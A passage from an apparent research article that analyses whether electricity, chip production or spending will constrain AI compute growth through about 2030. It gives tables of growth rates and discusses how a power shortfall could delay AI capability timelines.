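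A little under 70 percent of that, or about 255 GW, would be in the United States. The American grid would fall far short of supplying it, much as in SemiAnalysis's forecast. So even a forecast in which chips run short first may be too high unless companies build an enormous amount of on-site power.

### Whether compute growth has slowed

Growth has slowed since 2023, though not by every measure:

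| Measure of computing power | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter | About 6-fold in 2023 | About 2.5-fold since 2024 |
| All AI chips in the world | About 3.3-fold on average since 2022 | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| OpenAI's compute | About 4-fold in 2024 | About 4-fold in 2025 |
| Largest single site | | About 3.3-fold since August 2024 |

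The sales figures come from Epoch AI, which found in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months. Growth showed signs of slowing further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, which hadn't yet appeared in its sales through July.

The world total comes from Epoch AI and, for the latest year, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The total's growth probably slowed as a delayed effect of the 2023 surge ending, which doesn't necessarily indicate a new problem. When sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the total's annual growth gradually approaches 2.5-fold too.

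Frontier labs have avoided the slowdown so far by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of power in 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI's power would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from 3-fold before.

### Power, chips or money

Rising spending accounts for most of the current pace. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 30 percent more computing every year. Together these imply that computing purchases grow about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales. The 6-fold growth in 2023 started from a much smaller base and came from a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT's release.

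Spending shows no sign that a lack of power has held buyers back. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the cloud companies spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected. Demand isn't limiting the buildout either, since Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about 10-fold a year and supply only 3- to 4-fold.

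Money could become a tighter limit later in the decade. Once labs have little of other companies' compute left to take over, keeping up 4-fold growth would require worldwide spending to more than double every year, from a base of around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Chips are also in short supply. The research firm Enverus considers advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a finished chip, the main near-term bottleneck (EnergyNow, 2026). It expects chipmakers to produce 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. If that counts only the chips' own power, the data centers around them would need about 62 GW. SemiAnalysis expects the United States alone to add 84 GW that year. If Enverus is right, chips would run short before power does, and the largest power shortfalls wouldn't happen.

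A power shortage is harder to rule out, because the sales data include chips that are still waiting for electricity. A shortage would first lengthen the time between buying chips and using them, and would reduce orders only later. The limited evidence on installation times is encouraging. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in May 2025 and only weeks by late that year. However, Wood Mackenzie found that developers added 25 GW to their data center plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (reported in Munis 2026). Many planned projects are speculative, so this is weak evidence about how many will open.

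Power shortages have probably delayed individual data centers without yet slowing the worldwide buildout much. Power could become the main limit around 2028 if chip production keeps growing and on-site power plants come online late.

### Why advance warning matters

Suppose a company plans to open a 2 GW campus in January 2029, but the utility can supply only half the power until January 2030. If the company finds out in December 2026, it can order small gas turbines in time to open at full power. If it finds out in December 2028, the turbines would arrive after the grid power does. The campus would then run at half power for a year, and its effective compute would be about four months behind schedule. The computing lost to idle chips would also be worth about $16 billion at the rental prices that Newkirk and colleagues use.

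A company with enough warning can also choose another site, postpone buying chips or start applying for permits before it has all the funding. Edelman and Ho think labs could keep training compute growing for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute. They estimate that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, compared with four to five for an advanced chip factory. Given the same warning, a power shortage should be easier to fix than a chip shortage.

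Advance warning of a power shortfall helps a single company more than it helps the whole industry, because companies may all try to order the same turbines. Gas pipelines and local permits can also take longer to secure than the warning period allows.

A planned interruption at one lab may cause very little delay. If a lab chose to start a training run six weeks late, it could continue its smaller experiments in the meantime, and its competitors would keep working. An industry-wide power shortage would be harder to work around.

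### Short and long timelines

A shortage can't delay a capability that arrives before it. Suppose power growth stays on trend for two years and then falls from 2-fold to 1.3-fold, with the other inputs unchanged:

| Gain in effective compute needed | Time on trend | Time with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | None |
| 1,000-fold | 3.2 years | 3.6 years | 4 months |
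| 1,000,000-fold | 6.5 years | 7.6 years | 14 months |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as the median date for AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. His co-forecaster Eli Lifland put it at mid-2030. A power shortage that began in 2029 would come too late to affect Kokotajlo's date but could push back Lifland's.

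If AI systems take over much of the research before power runs short, algorithms might also keep improving quickly despite slower growth in compute. A severe shortage would still slow those systems down, since they run on compute too.

Longer timelines also leave more time to add supply. New reactors and transmission lines that can't help in 2030 could be running by the mid-2030s. If power caught up with its earlier trend, most of the delay would disappear, and the rest would come from research that labs had missed. Capabilities due in the early 2030s may therefore face the longest delays, because the shortage would have had time to grow but the new reactors and transmission lines would not yet be running.
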